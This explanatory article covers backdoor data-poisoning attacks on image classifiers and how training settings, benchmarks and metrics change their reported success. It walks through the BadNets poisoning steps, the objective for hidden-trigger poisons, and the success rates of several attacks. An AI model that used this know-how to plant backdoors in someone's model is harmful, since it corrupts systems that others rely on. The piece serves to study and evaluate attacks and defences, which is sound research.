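# How training configuration changes the success of backdoor poisoning attacks, and why defence evaluations are hard to generalise

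## What is a poisoning backdoor, and how is its success measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers most often use data poisoning, which means putting altered examples in the training data so that the model learns to respond to the trigger. Some instead tamper with the training code or edit the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The word "victim" refers to both the party that trains on the poisoned data and the resulting model.

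Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack and gave it the name that researchers still use. They poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits and then one of American traffic signs. To test the traffic-sign classifier outside its dataset, they photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The error of the digit classifiers with a single-target backdoor on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned classifier's, so an owner who checked accuracy on a private set of clean images would find nothing wrong.

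### BadNets on CIFAR-10, step by step

Later work leans heavily on small benchmark datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), went through 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had faced their tests on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the digit set that Gu and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and keep 10,000 for testing. A BadNets attack on it goes like this:

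1. The attacker picks a target class, say "aeroplane", and a patch. The experiments in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) used a checkerboard of four pixels, out of the 1,024 in each image.
2. The attacker picks 500 of the 50,000 training images at random and stamps the patch on each. The share of poisoned examples in the training set, here 1%, is the poisoning rate (the absolute number, 500, is the poison count, and the two come apart when the dataset grows).
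3. The attacker changes the label of all 500 to "aeroplane". A frog with a patch is now, as far as the training data go, an aeroplane.
4. The victim trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way, which means adjusting the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The 500 stamped pictures have little in common except the patch, so a model that fits their labels has learned that the patch means "aeroplane".
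5. The evaluator tests the trained model twice, once on the clean test images and once on test images that carry the patch.

The first test measures clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly. The second measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model puts in the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack.

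A backdoor attack can succeed on CIFAR-10 with less than 1% of the training set poisoned. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran BadNets against ResNet18, a common convolutional network (one that slides small filters over the image). They reached 100% ASR with 5% of the training set poisoned and with 0.3%, which is 150 images. Clean accuracy was 94.5% at the 5% rate and 94.7% at the 0.3% rate, compared with 94.7% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

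The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which test images are counted. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 already belong to the target class, aeroplanes, and a clean model would classify most of them correctly with or without the patch. Including them therefore gives an ASR of nearly 10% even if the attack has no effect. Without them, the ASR of a clean model is still not exactly zero, because every model makes mistakes and some of them land in the target class. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) recorded an ASR of 0.66% with no poison in the data. Results also vary between repeats of the same attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report large swings in *BackdoorBench*, which they attribute to the random choice of which images to poison.

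When an attack fails on a triggered image, the model may still misclassify it. For example, it may label a frog with a patch as "truck" when the attacker's target is another class. Wu and colleagues account for these cases with a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither the target class nor their true class.

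Even the poisoning rate has two definitions. Another paper titled *SoK* (Abad, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, while *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) divides it by the size of the final training set. The two rates are equal if the attacker replaces clean images, as in the example above. If the attacker instead adds 12,500 stamped copies to CIFAR-10, the first definition gives 25% and the second 20%.

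### Attacks that leave the labels alone

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Someone inspecting the data might notice a frog labelled as an aeroplane. A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. On CIFAR-10 this limits the poisoning rate to 10%, because each class makes up a tenth of the data. Five hundred poisoned images would still be 1% of the dataset, but they would also be 10% of the aeroplane images.

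Clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, are harder to carry out. An aeroplane image with a patch and the label "aeroplane" teaches the model very little about the patch, because the model can already predict the label from the wings and the sky. Attackers therefore usually alter the poisoned images further to make their ordinary content less useful to the model, and the size of this alteration greatly affects the attack success rate (ASR). *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tested one well-known clean-label attack on two networks, using CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate. The maximum change allowed to any pixel varied from 8 to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and the ASR ranged from 12% to 84%.

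Abad, Krček and colleagues regard clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat, and found that defence papers rarely test against them.

### Who controls the training

In the worked example, the attacker's part ends at step 3. Gu and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, a dishonest contractor who trains the model. The user sends the contractor a network design, receives trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. This attacker can poison the data, and can also change the learning rate or batch size, or set the weights by hand. In some of the digit attacks, training did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size. So even in the founding paper, some of the successes depended on both poisoned data and training settings that the attacker had adjusted to suit it.

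The tests in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) went further in the same direction. For each attack, the experimenters trained 50 models on CIFAR-10 and kept the one that the trigger damaged most, among those that classified at least 75% of clean images correctly. This is a fair test of an attack by a contractor, who can train many models and deliver only the most successful one.

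Abad, Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of the training set but knows neither the model nor the training algorithm. Someone else chooses the training settings for clean accuracy, usually after the attacker has finished. Because this attacker cannot choose the settings or pick the best run, the best of 50 runs is weak evidence of how well their attack would work.

### What the victim chooses

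Hyperparameters are the settings that the victim fixes before training. The CIFAR-10 training recipe in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* is a fairly ordinary example.

The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors. The recipe uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the error. The best-known alternative, Adam, adapts the step length for each weight separately. The learning rate, which sets the step length, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at two points during training. The batch size, 128, is the number of examples processed before each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and one of the two networks, VGG-19, trained for 164 epochs, or roughly 64,000 steps. Momentum, set to 0.9, carries most of the previous step's direction into the next. Weight decay, set to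 0.0001, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one of them.

The poisoning rate and batch size determine how many poisoned images the model sees in each batch on average. At a 1% poisoning rate, a batch of 128 contains a little more than one poisoned image on average, while most batches of 32 contain none.

Data augmentation means showing the model randomly altered copies of the training images, so that it does not memorise them pixel by pixel. The recipe adds a four-pixel border to each image and then cuts out a 32-by-32 square at random, which shifts the picture a little each time. A small trigger patch in the corner can be cropped out. Wu and colleagues, in an earlier 2024 version of *BackdoorBench*, suspected this had happened when they saw that the training error on BadNets images did not fall below the error on clean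 ones, although the trigger worked well at test time. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* could not have this problem because it cropped the images before stamping the trigger on them, an order that a real data supplier cannot choose.

The victim also chooses whether to train from scratch, starting with random weights, or to fine-tune a model that has already learned a related task. Fine-tuning often adjusts only the last layers and needs far less data and computing time. It also changes the weights in smaller steps. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the learning rate was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Fine-tuning adds a second possible source of backdoors, since the downloaded model may already contain one. Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned classifier of American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, and the new model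 classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

The training configuration consists of the architecture, starting weights, hyperparameters and data pipeline. A poor choice can make a model perform badly on its ordinary task even without a backdoor. Abad, Xu and colleagues trained VGG on Tiny ImageNet and got about 37% accuracy with Adam and about 72% with SGD.

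### What defences do, and when

Defences differ mostly in what they assume the defender has access to. Before training, the defender has the data and can look for poisoned examples to remove, for instance by searching for images whose internal representations in a network differ from those of the rest of their class. During training, the defender controls the process and can try to teach the model the ordinary task without the trigger. Error on poisoned examples tends to fall faster than error on clean ones, so one method finds the examples the model learns unusually quickly and makes the model unlearn them. After training, the defender may have only the finished model and a small set of clean images. They can then, for example, test the model for a backdoor, remove the neurons that seem to carry it, or fine-tune on the clean images to try to weaken it. Other defences screen the inputs to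 a model already in use.

Abad, Krček and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed work after training and 33% during it. They think this focus neglects the earlier stages, when a defender can still keep the backdoor out.

A defence is good if it brings ASR down and leaves clean accuracy where it was, so its score depends on the undefended baseline, the ASR and clean accuracy that the same attack reaches in the same configuration with no defence. Wu and colleagues combine the two changes in a defence effectiveness rate (DER):

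DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts ASR from 100% to 5% while lowering clean accuracy by two points scores 0.965. But if the attack reached only 20% ASR, a defence that removes the backdoor completely without lowering clean accuracy scores 0.6. Averaging these scores over several attacks therefore penalises a defence when some of the attacks were weak to begin with.

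### ASR and the training configuration

A defence can only be tested against an attack that works, so evaluators adjust their experiments to get one. For traffic signs, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* raised the poisoning rate of the checkerboard patch from 1% to 2%, and that of a single-pixel trigger from 1% to 4%, to make the triggers easier to learn on larger images. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 32, except for the clean-label attack, where it used the attack's original settings, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50, "for an effective attack". These choices are sensible, but they mean that the reported ASR depends partly on the settings the evaluators chose.

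The name of an attack does not fully specify the experiment. "BadNets on CIFAR-10" can mean a four-pixel checkerboard on 1% of the images with a ResNet-50 or, in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a three-by-three square on 25% of them with a VGG-19 or a ResNet-34. In the attack papers that Abad, Xu and colleagues surveyed, poisoning rates range from 0.5% to 50%.

Testing only BadNets can hide how much an attack's success rate (ASR) varies between networks. Tajalli and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, and BadNets reached 100% ASR on all of them. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, reached 98.5% on ResNet18 but 22.1% on ViT-Small, a transformer (a design that cuts the image into tiles and relates them to one another). Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned images look ordinary inside the network, reached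 53.9% on ResNet18 and 83.5% on ViT-Small. WaNet therefore ranks above Adap-Blend on ResNet18 and below it on ViT-Small. The architecture may not be the whole cause, because ViT-Small also learned the ordinary task less well, with a clean accuracy of 80.6% against 94.7% for ResNet18.

ASR measures an attack's success on a particular model trained in a particular way, but papers tend to report it as a property of the attack. The usual table has a row or column for each attack, with the training settings in an appendix, and later papers quote the ASR without those settings.

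## How much does a published attack's success change when the experiment changes?

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) confirmed that four published attacks worked under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one part of each experiment at a time. Most of the changes were ordinary choices that a victim might make without thinking about security, such as randomly cropping the training images or using a more common network. Several of them cut an attack's success rate from over 80% to 10% or less.

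### Four attacks that leave the labels correct

In all four attacks, the attacker keeps the labels and makes small, computed changes to the pixels. These are meant to change how a network represents an image internally while a person sees little difference. The largest permitted change to any pixel is written as ε, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

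In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters each image to raise a classifier's error on it, then adds a small patch. The alteration makes the image's ordinary content less useful to the model.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to keep the patch out of the training data altogether. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify frogs with a patch as aeroplanes. They take aeroplane photographs and adjust the pixels until a network represents them much as it represents patched frogs. If f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x, the attacker minimises

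‖f(altered aeroplane) − f(frog with patch)‖²

without changing any pixel by more than ε. The altered image still looks like an aeroplane, so its label is correct. A model that learns to label such representations "aeroplane" will tend to do the same for a patched frog, although it never saw one in training.

Feature collision and convex polytope use no trigger, so they are not backdoor attacks. The attacker picks one test image, the target, and tries to make the model misclassify that image alone. Feature collision moves the representation of each poisoned image close to the target's. Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisoned images, so that its representation is a weighted average of theirs. A linear final layer that gives all the surrounding images the same label must then give the target that label too. Both attacks depend on a network's internal representations in the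 same way as the hidden-trigger attack.

### The baselines

The original experiments all used CIFAR-10 but had little else in common, and the baselines kept these differences. For the clean-label backdoor, the victim trained a narrow ResNet from scratch on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the victim retrained only the last layer of a variant of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with 800 poisoned images. For feature collision, the victim took another AlexNet variant, already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it for 20 more epochs on the same data with 50 poisoned images. For convex polytope, the victim retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images, five of them poisoned.

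For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly drew one of ten trained networks, a target and a class to poison. Over 100 trials, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time, the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%, feature collision 92% and convex polytope 88%. These are shares of trials, so they include variation between networks and classes, which the ASR of a single model does not capture.

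The standard error of a success rate p over 100 trials is √(p(1−p)/100), which is 3.5 points at 86% and 5 points at 50%. Near 50%, two results from 100 trials each have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Such figures can also change between versions of a paper, as the hidden-trigger baseline did when it rose from 59% in the 2020 preprint to 69% in the later version.

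Even a faithful baseline can be harder than the original test. Saha and colleagues evaluated their attack on CIFAR-10 with two-class classifiers, fine-tuned on 1,500 images of each class. With 800 poisoned images added, the patch cut accuracy on the source class from 99% to 18%. In the rebuilt version, the classifier had ten classes and the 800 images were 1.6% of the training set. In Saha and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments, the success rate also varied with the number of classes. With 400 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 69% of patched images in a 20-class classifier and 36% in a 1,000-class one.

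### One change at a time

The table gives the success rate, in per cent, after each single change to the baseline.

| Change | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 86 | 69 | 92 | 88 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, with Adam | – | – | 42 | 37 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, with SGD | 1 | 11 | 51 | 12 |
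| ResNet-18 as victim | 80 | 18 | 4 | 88 |
| ε = 8/255 | 10 | 59 | 7 | 80 |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 2 | 25 | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's architecture unknown to attacker | 86 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Normalisation (rescaling each colour channel's pixel values to a common range) and augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) together reduced the attacks' success most consistently. According to the main text, models trained with SGD are also much harder to poison than models trained with Adam. The appendix supports this for convex polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD (the main text has 19%). Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD, at 51% against 42%, but the difference is within sampling error. No run changed the optimiser alone. The hidden-trigger baseline already used SGD and normalised data, so its fall from 69% to 11% must come from augmentation.

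The baseline victim models were also rather poor classifiers. The AlexNet variant in the feature-collision baseline classified 74% of clean test images correctly, and about 86% when trained with normalisation, augmentation and SGD. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 87% to 95% with normalisation and augmentation. Someone training a model only for accuracy would therefore make the same changes that weakened the attacks.

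The effect of changing the architecture varied widely between attacks. The clean-label backdoor lost six points, which is within sampling error, while feature collision almost stopped working. Convex polytope stayed at 88% because its baseline victim was already a ResNet-18. The hidden-trigger backdoor reached 18% against ResNet-18, but only 2% when the attacker computed the poisoned images on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18. The 18% presumably comes from poisons computed on a ResNet-18. If so, much of the attack's remaining success depended on knowing the victim's network. The clean-label backdoor kept its 86% in the last row because the attacker's network already differed from the victim's in its baseline.

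Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the tighter pixel limit significantly weakened every attack. Their results support this for the clean-label backdoor and feature collision. Convex polytope's success fell by eight points and the hidden-trigger backdoor's by ten, but either drop could be due to chance. The limit restricted feature collision the most, because the original version had only a penalty for changing the photograph and no fixed limit. One of its poisoned cats was no longer recognisable as a cat, so the original attack was hardly "clean-label".

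Three of the baselines were described as transfer learning, but the victim's network had already been trained on CIFAR-10 before it was given the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Pretraining on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 other classes, makes the experiment real transfer learning. The 2020 preprint concluded that attacks designed for transfer learning do better in this setting, but in its appendix only convex polytope does. The success rates of feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor both fell substantially.

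The trigger also had a large effect. The clean-label backdoor originally used a 3 by 3 pixel patch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor used an 8 by 8 patch. With a 5 by 5 patch, the clean-label attack's success rate rose to 97% and the hidden-trigger attack's fell to 33%. Schwarzschild and colleagues then swapped the two patch patterns while keeping each attack's original patch size. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell by eight percentage points, and the clean-label attack's fell from 86% to 2%, almost as large a drop as when the victim used normalisation and augmentation.

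Flipping the target image horizontally at test time cut the success rates of the triggerless attacks to 7% for feature collision and 40% for convex polytope, which matters if the target is a real object that a camera will see from a new angle. Using random class pairs instead of those from the original papers raised success from 80% to 92% for feature collision and from 83% to 88% for convex polytope. These differences are smaller than the paper suggests when it describes success rates as changing dramatically with random classes.

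### The same poisoning rate on a larger dataset

Attack papers usually state the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate. To test whether the rate is enough to describe an attack, Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. They kept each attack's other settings at their baseline values.

| Poisoned / all training images | Clean-label backdoor (%) | Hidden-trigger backdoor (%) | Feature collision (%) | Convex polytope (%) |
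|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 6 | 26 | 46 | 100 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 10 | 50 | 63 | 88 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30 | 59 | 72 | 55 |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68 | 62 | 80 | 43 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92 | 53 | 78 | 26 |

The poisoning rate is the same throughout this table, but the attacks' success changes with dataset size, and in different directions. Convex polytope became steadily weaker as the dataset grew, while feature collision became stronger. The clean-label backdoor hardly worked on up to 20,000 images, then climbed to 92% as the dataset grew further. With 20,000 images, the hidden-trigger backdoor was far ahead of the clean-label one, 56% to 4%, but with the full dataset it was far behind.

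Part of this could come from the baselines, since each attack kept its own network and training method. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with identical settings for all four attacks. The two backdoor attacks never exceeded 10% success. The ranking of the two triggerless attacks still reversed, with convex polytope ahead 19% to 2% on 500 images and feature collision ahead 18% to 4% on 50,000. Both gaps are more than three standard errors. This is the best evidence in the study that a ranking of attacks can depend on dataset size even when the poisoning rate, network and training recipe are the same.

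### A common benchmark, and a reversal that may not be real

Because the attacks reacted so differently to changes in the experiment, their published success rates are weak evidence of which is stronger. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, backdoor patches measure 5 by 5 pixels, and the victim model is trained with SGD, normalisation, crops and flips. Each attack is tested on the same 100 random draws of target and poisoned class. *APBench*, a later benchmark for poisoning attacks that aim to make data useless for training, was built in response to the same problem of mismatched experiments.

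In the transfer-learning test, a network is first pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the victim then trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The test is white-box if the attacker has the victim's exact network and black-box if the victim uses a different architecture. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a new network on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The scores below, shown beside the baselines, are from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark website.

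| Attack | Baseline (%) | Transfer, white-box (%) | Transfer, black-box (%) | From scratch, mean of three networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |

(The website has 2.67% for the hidden-trigger backdoor from scratch, but its scores on the three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%.)

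The clean-label attack leads the other backdoor by 17 points in the baseline but trails it by five points in the benchmark's white-box test. The lead is 2.9 standard errors, so it is probably real, at least for the two baseline set-ups. The deficit is about 1.35 standard errors, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Two equally strong attacks would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five.

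Both scores are also close to what a clean model would produce by accident. The benchmark's ResNet-18 classifies about 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after transfer. If its mistakes were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, it would put an image in any particular wrong class about 2% of the time without an attack. A score of 5% in 100 trials is within sampling error of that rate.

The paper reports the white-box test twice, and the order does not reverse in the appendix version, where the clean-label backdoor scored 3% and the hidden-trigger one 2%. The hidden-trigger attack's two scores, 10% and 2%, differ by more than chance would usually produce, so some setting may have changed between the runs. The strongest evidence for the reversal comes from a variant with 250 poisoned images, where the hidden-trigger attack reached 10% and the clean-label attack 1%. With 100 poisoned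 images, both scored 2%. These results support the conclusion that the clean-label attack's lead vanished on the benchmark, but they are only weak evidence that the hidden-trigger attack overtook it.

### What the study did not test

All four attacks rely on computed, nearly invisible changes to correctly labelled images, and the experiments used only small images, mostly from CIFAR-10 with some tests on Tiny ImageNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test a simple dirty-label attack such as BadNets at a high poisoning rate. BadNets reached 100% ASR on all three networks that Tajalli and colleagues trained, so the collapse of the optimised attacks is no reason to expect BadNets to collapse too. The 2020 preprint concluded that many poisoning methods "do not pose a practical threat". The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that existing methods may not generalise to realistic settings.

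The one-change design shows the effect of a change from only one starting point, and the four starting points differ. The clean-label backdoor lost 85 points under augmentation and the hidden-trigger backdoor lost 58, but this doesn't show that the clean-label attack is more sensitive, because the victims had different networks and trained different parts of them. The results also don't show how two changes combine.

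### Attacks built for training from scratch

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) showed that hidden poison can work against a victim who trains a fresh network, despite the near-zero scores in the from-scratch test. Souri and colleagues first repeated that test on the two older backdoors, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16/255. The hidden-trigger attack averaged 4.1% over three architectures and the clean-label attack 3.7%. The clean-label result is far below the 86% baseline, which had the same poison count and pixel limit. However, the networks were different, and Souri and colleagues had to make the attack's changes fainter to stay within the limit. Two members of the team had also worked on the benchmark, so the check is useful but not fully independent.

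The paper's own attack, which also keeps the trigger out of the training data, averaged 80.5% in the same comparison. The older attacks assume a fixed network. This one alters the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants, and it accounts for how the model changes as it trains on them.

That made the attack much more robust to retraining, though its success still depended on the set-up. The success rate was 85% on ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the architecture but not the starting weights. Poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only 29% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 32% against VGG11. Computing them on several architectures, excluding the victim's, raised the average to 54%. Under the benchmark's pixel limit of 8/255, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 85% to 37%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned,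 the success rate was 44%.

Souri and colleagues also warn that the individual runs behind these averages varied widely, from fooling the model on almost every patched image to having little effect. Even with nominally the same settings, the attack's average success rate against VGG11 was 75% in one experiment and 87% in another, probably because the random pairs of classes differed.

*Witches' Brew* (2020), a triggerless attack, alters training images so that they push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants. It is the strongest from-scratch attack on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 list, with success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Its lead did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of convex polytope, scored 44% from scratch and *Witches' Brew* 32%, a gap within sampling error. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope had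 scored about 2%.

In June 2026 the benchmark's website still listed only the paper's six attacks, without the one by Souri and colleagues. Anyone submitting an attack must put all 100 batches of poisoned images online, so that others can check the scores without computing the poisons again. Feature collision's black-box score on Tiny ImageNet is 32% on the site but 2% in the paper's appendix.

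## Why does the way a model is trained decide whether it learns the trigger?

A poisoned training set contains two tasks, the ordinary one and a much rarer one that links the trigger to the target class. Learning the rare task requires moving some of the model's weights away from the values that suit the ordinary one. Weight decay pulls those weights back, and training may end before they have moved far enough. The victim sets the weight decay and the length of training, so the same poison can produce a working backdoor in one model and fail in another.

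### A toy model

This part uses a toy model with one trainable weight and one trigger. Real networks are more complex, but this model can be solved exactly, and the solution has a threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives each input a score and predicts the target class when the score is positive. An input from another class scores −1. The attacker adds a trigger, which the classifier receives as a feature of size s, and labels the input +1. If only the weight w on that feature changes, the triggered input scores −1 + sw, which is 2 − sw below its label.

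A fraction p of the training examples carries the trigger. With squared error and weight decay of strength L, training minimises

(p/2)(2 − sw)² + (L/2)w²

The first term shrinks as w grows towards 2/s, while the second term grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

sw = 2ps² / (ps² + L)

The prediction flips to the target class when sw exceeds 1, which happens when

ps² > L

With a trigger size of s = 1 and a weight decay of L = 0.001, the attacker has to poison more than 0.1% of the data, or 50 images in CIFAR-10. Raising L to 0.01 raises this threshold to 1%, or 500 images. The threshold falls with the square of the trigger's size, so doubling the size cuts the required poisoning rate to a quarter. Only this general relationship carries over to real models, not the specific thresholds. A typical weight decay of 0.0001 would give a threshold of five CIFAR-10 images, but that number means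 little because s has no natural scale in a network with millions of weights.

The same weight decay barely affects the ordinary task. If every training example shares a feature of size 1 that supports its correct label, the feature ends up with 1/(1 + L) of its ideal weight, which is 99% at L = 0.01. A range of decay strengths therefore blocks the backdoor but has little effect on ordinary predictions. However, real data also contain legitimate patterns that only a few examples share, and weight decay suppresses those along with the trigger.

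The toy model also shows how much a clean-label attacker has to alter the poisoned images. If an image scores c before the attacker adds the trigger, the formula becomes sw = (1 − c)ps²/(ps² + L), which is zero at c = 1. To flip a test image that scores −1, the attacker needs poisoned images with c below zero, so their content apart from the trigger must point to the wrong class.

### Limited training time

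Without weight decay, w heads for 2/s whatever the poisoning rate, and the question is whether it gets far enough before training stops. At learning rate r, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error, 2 − sw, by (1 − rps²). The error starts at 2 and the prediction flips when it reaches 1, so the flip takes about

ln 2 / (rps²) steps

With r = 0.1, p = 0.1% and s = 1, that is 6,931 steps. CIFAR-10 gives 391 steps per epoch at a batch size of 128, so the backdoor appears after about 18 epochs. At a batch size of 1,024 there are only 49 steps per epoch, and it takes about 142 epochs. A victim who trains for 100 epochs would get a backdoor with the small batches and none with the large ones. (Practitioners often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which would cancel much of the difference.)

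The number of steps is the number of epochs E times the size of the dataset, divided by the batch size B. If m is the poison count, the condition for a flip becomes

E × m × r × s² / B > ln 2

When a model trains for a fixed number of epochs without weight decay, the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. When training runs long enough for weight decay to set the limit, success depends on the poisoning rate. Neither figure is enough to describe an attack unless the reader also knows whether the number of epochs or weight decay set the limit.

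Weight decay that is too weak to prevent the flip still delays it. The flip then takes about ln(2ps²/(ps² − L)) / (r(ps² + L)) steps. For the same 0.1% poisoning rate and batches of 128, raising L from 0 to 0.0005 delays the flip from 18 epochs to 24, L = 0.0009 delays it to 40, and at L = 0.001 the flip never happens.

### Learning curves on real classifiers

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured this competition on trained classifiers. They minimised

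error on clean examples + β × error on poisoned examples + λ × squared size of the weights

where λ plays the role of L in the toy. They raised β from 0, where the poison has no influence, to 1, where a poisoned example counts as much as a clean one, and at each value recorded the error on triggered test images. A curve that drops quickly belongs to a classifier that is easy to backdoor.

Most of the experiments trained simple classifiers (linear ones and support vector machines with a curved boundary) on two-class problems with 1,500 training images. Of these images, 10% were poisoned unless the experiment varied that share. For the colour photographs, a pre-trained AlexNet first converted the images into features. The curves dropped faster with weaker regularisation, more poison, and larger or more visible triggers, as in the toy example.

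Cinà and colleagues also found a region of settings in which the classifier did well on clean images but did not learn the backdoor. For classifiers with curved boundaries, this region had strong regularisation and a low-curvature boundary. It shrank when they made the trigger larger or more visible, which is consistent with the condition ps² > L. In one sentence, they place the region for linear classifiers at weak regularisation, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts their learning curves and conclusion.

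One explanation is that a classifier has to become more complex to fit the backdoor, and regularisation prevents this. The weights of the linear classifiers did grow as β increased, but the nonlinear classifiers, when flexible enough, learned the backdoor without this growth. Many of the training images that most influenced a test prediction contained the trigger in weakly regularised classifiers, but not in strongly regularised ones.

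The paper also proposes measuring vulnerability by the initial slope of the curve, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In the toy model, the slope before rescaling is proportional to ps²/L, so the measure makes sense for simple classifiers. For neural networks, it barely separates strong attacks from weak ones. A ResNet18 fine-tuned for 10 epochs had the same estimated value, 0.9955, with 5% and 15% of the data poisoned, although the ASR was 42% in one case and 88% in the other.

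### Spare capacity

Regularisation matters only if the model has the capacity to fit the backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers as the number of separate sets of unnatural inputs that the family can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They show that a backdoor attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker.

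If the corner pixels of every ordinary image are black, a linear classifier can put any weight on those pixels without changing its predictions on those images, so an attacker who brightens a corner can control the output. In general, if the data occupy s dimensions of a d-dimensional space (s here is not the trigger size), the memorisation capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. If the data fill a convex region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a capacity of zero on that region, because any change to their behaviour there would also change some ordinary predictions.

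In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the desired ASR, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the victim collects more data. The theorem has no minimum poisoning rate like the one set by ps² > L because it assumes that the victim finds a classifier with no training errors, without regularisation or a time limit. Setting L = 0 in the toy model also removes this minimum, since sw then equals 2 for any p above zero.

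Their paper also covers a victim who limits the size of the weights. If the data have a clear margin between the classes, the trigger is no longer than that margin, and there are enough poisoned examples, then no classifier within the limit fits the whole training set with the required margin. Some training error therefore remains, which a victim who expected none could treat as a warning, but the theorem does not show that the backdoor fails.

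A related theorem covers adversarial training, in which the victim minimises the worst-case error over every trigger the attacker might have used. Given enough data, this produces either a classifier that resists the backdoor or a training error high enough to reveal the poisoning. In a test on MNIST, the training error rose with the fraction of poisoned data. The victim has to know the set of possible triggers in advance, which is a strong assumption when the images are scraped from the web.

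### The size and direction of the trigger

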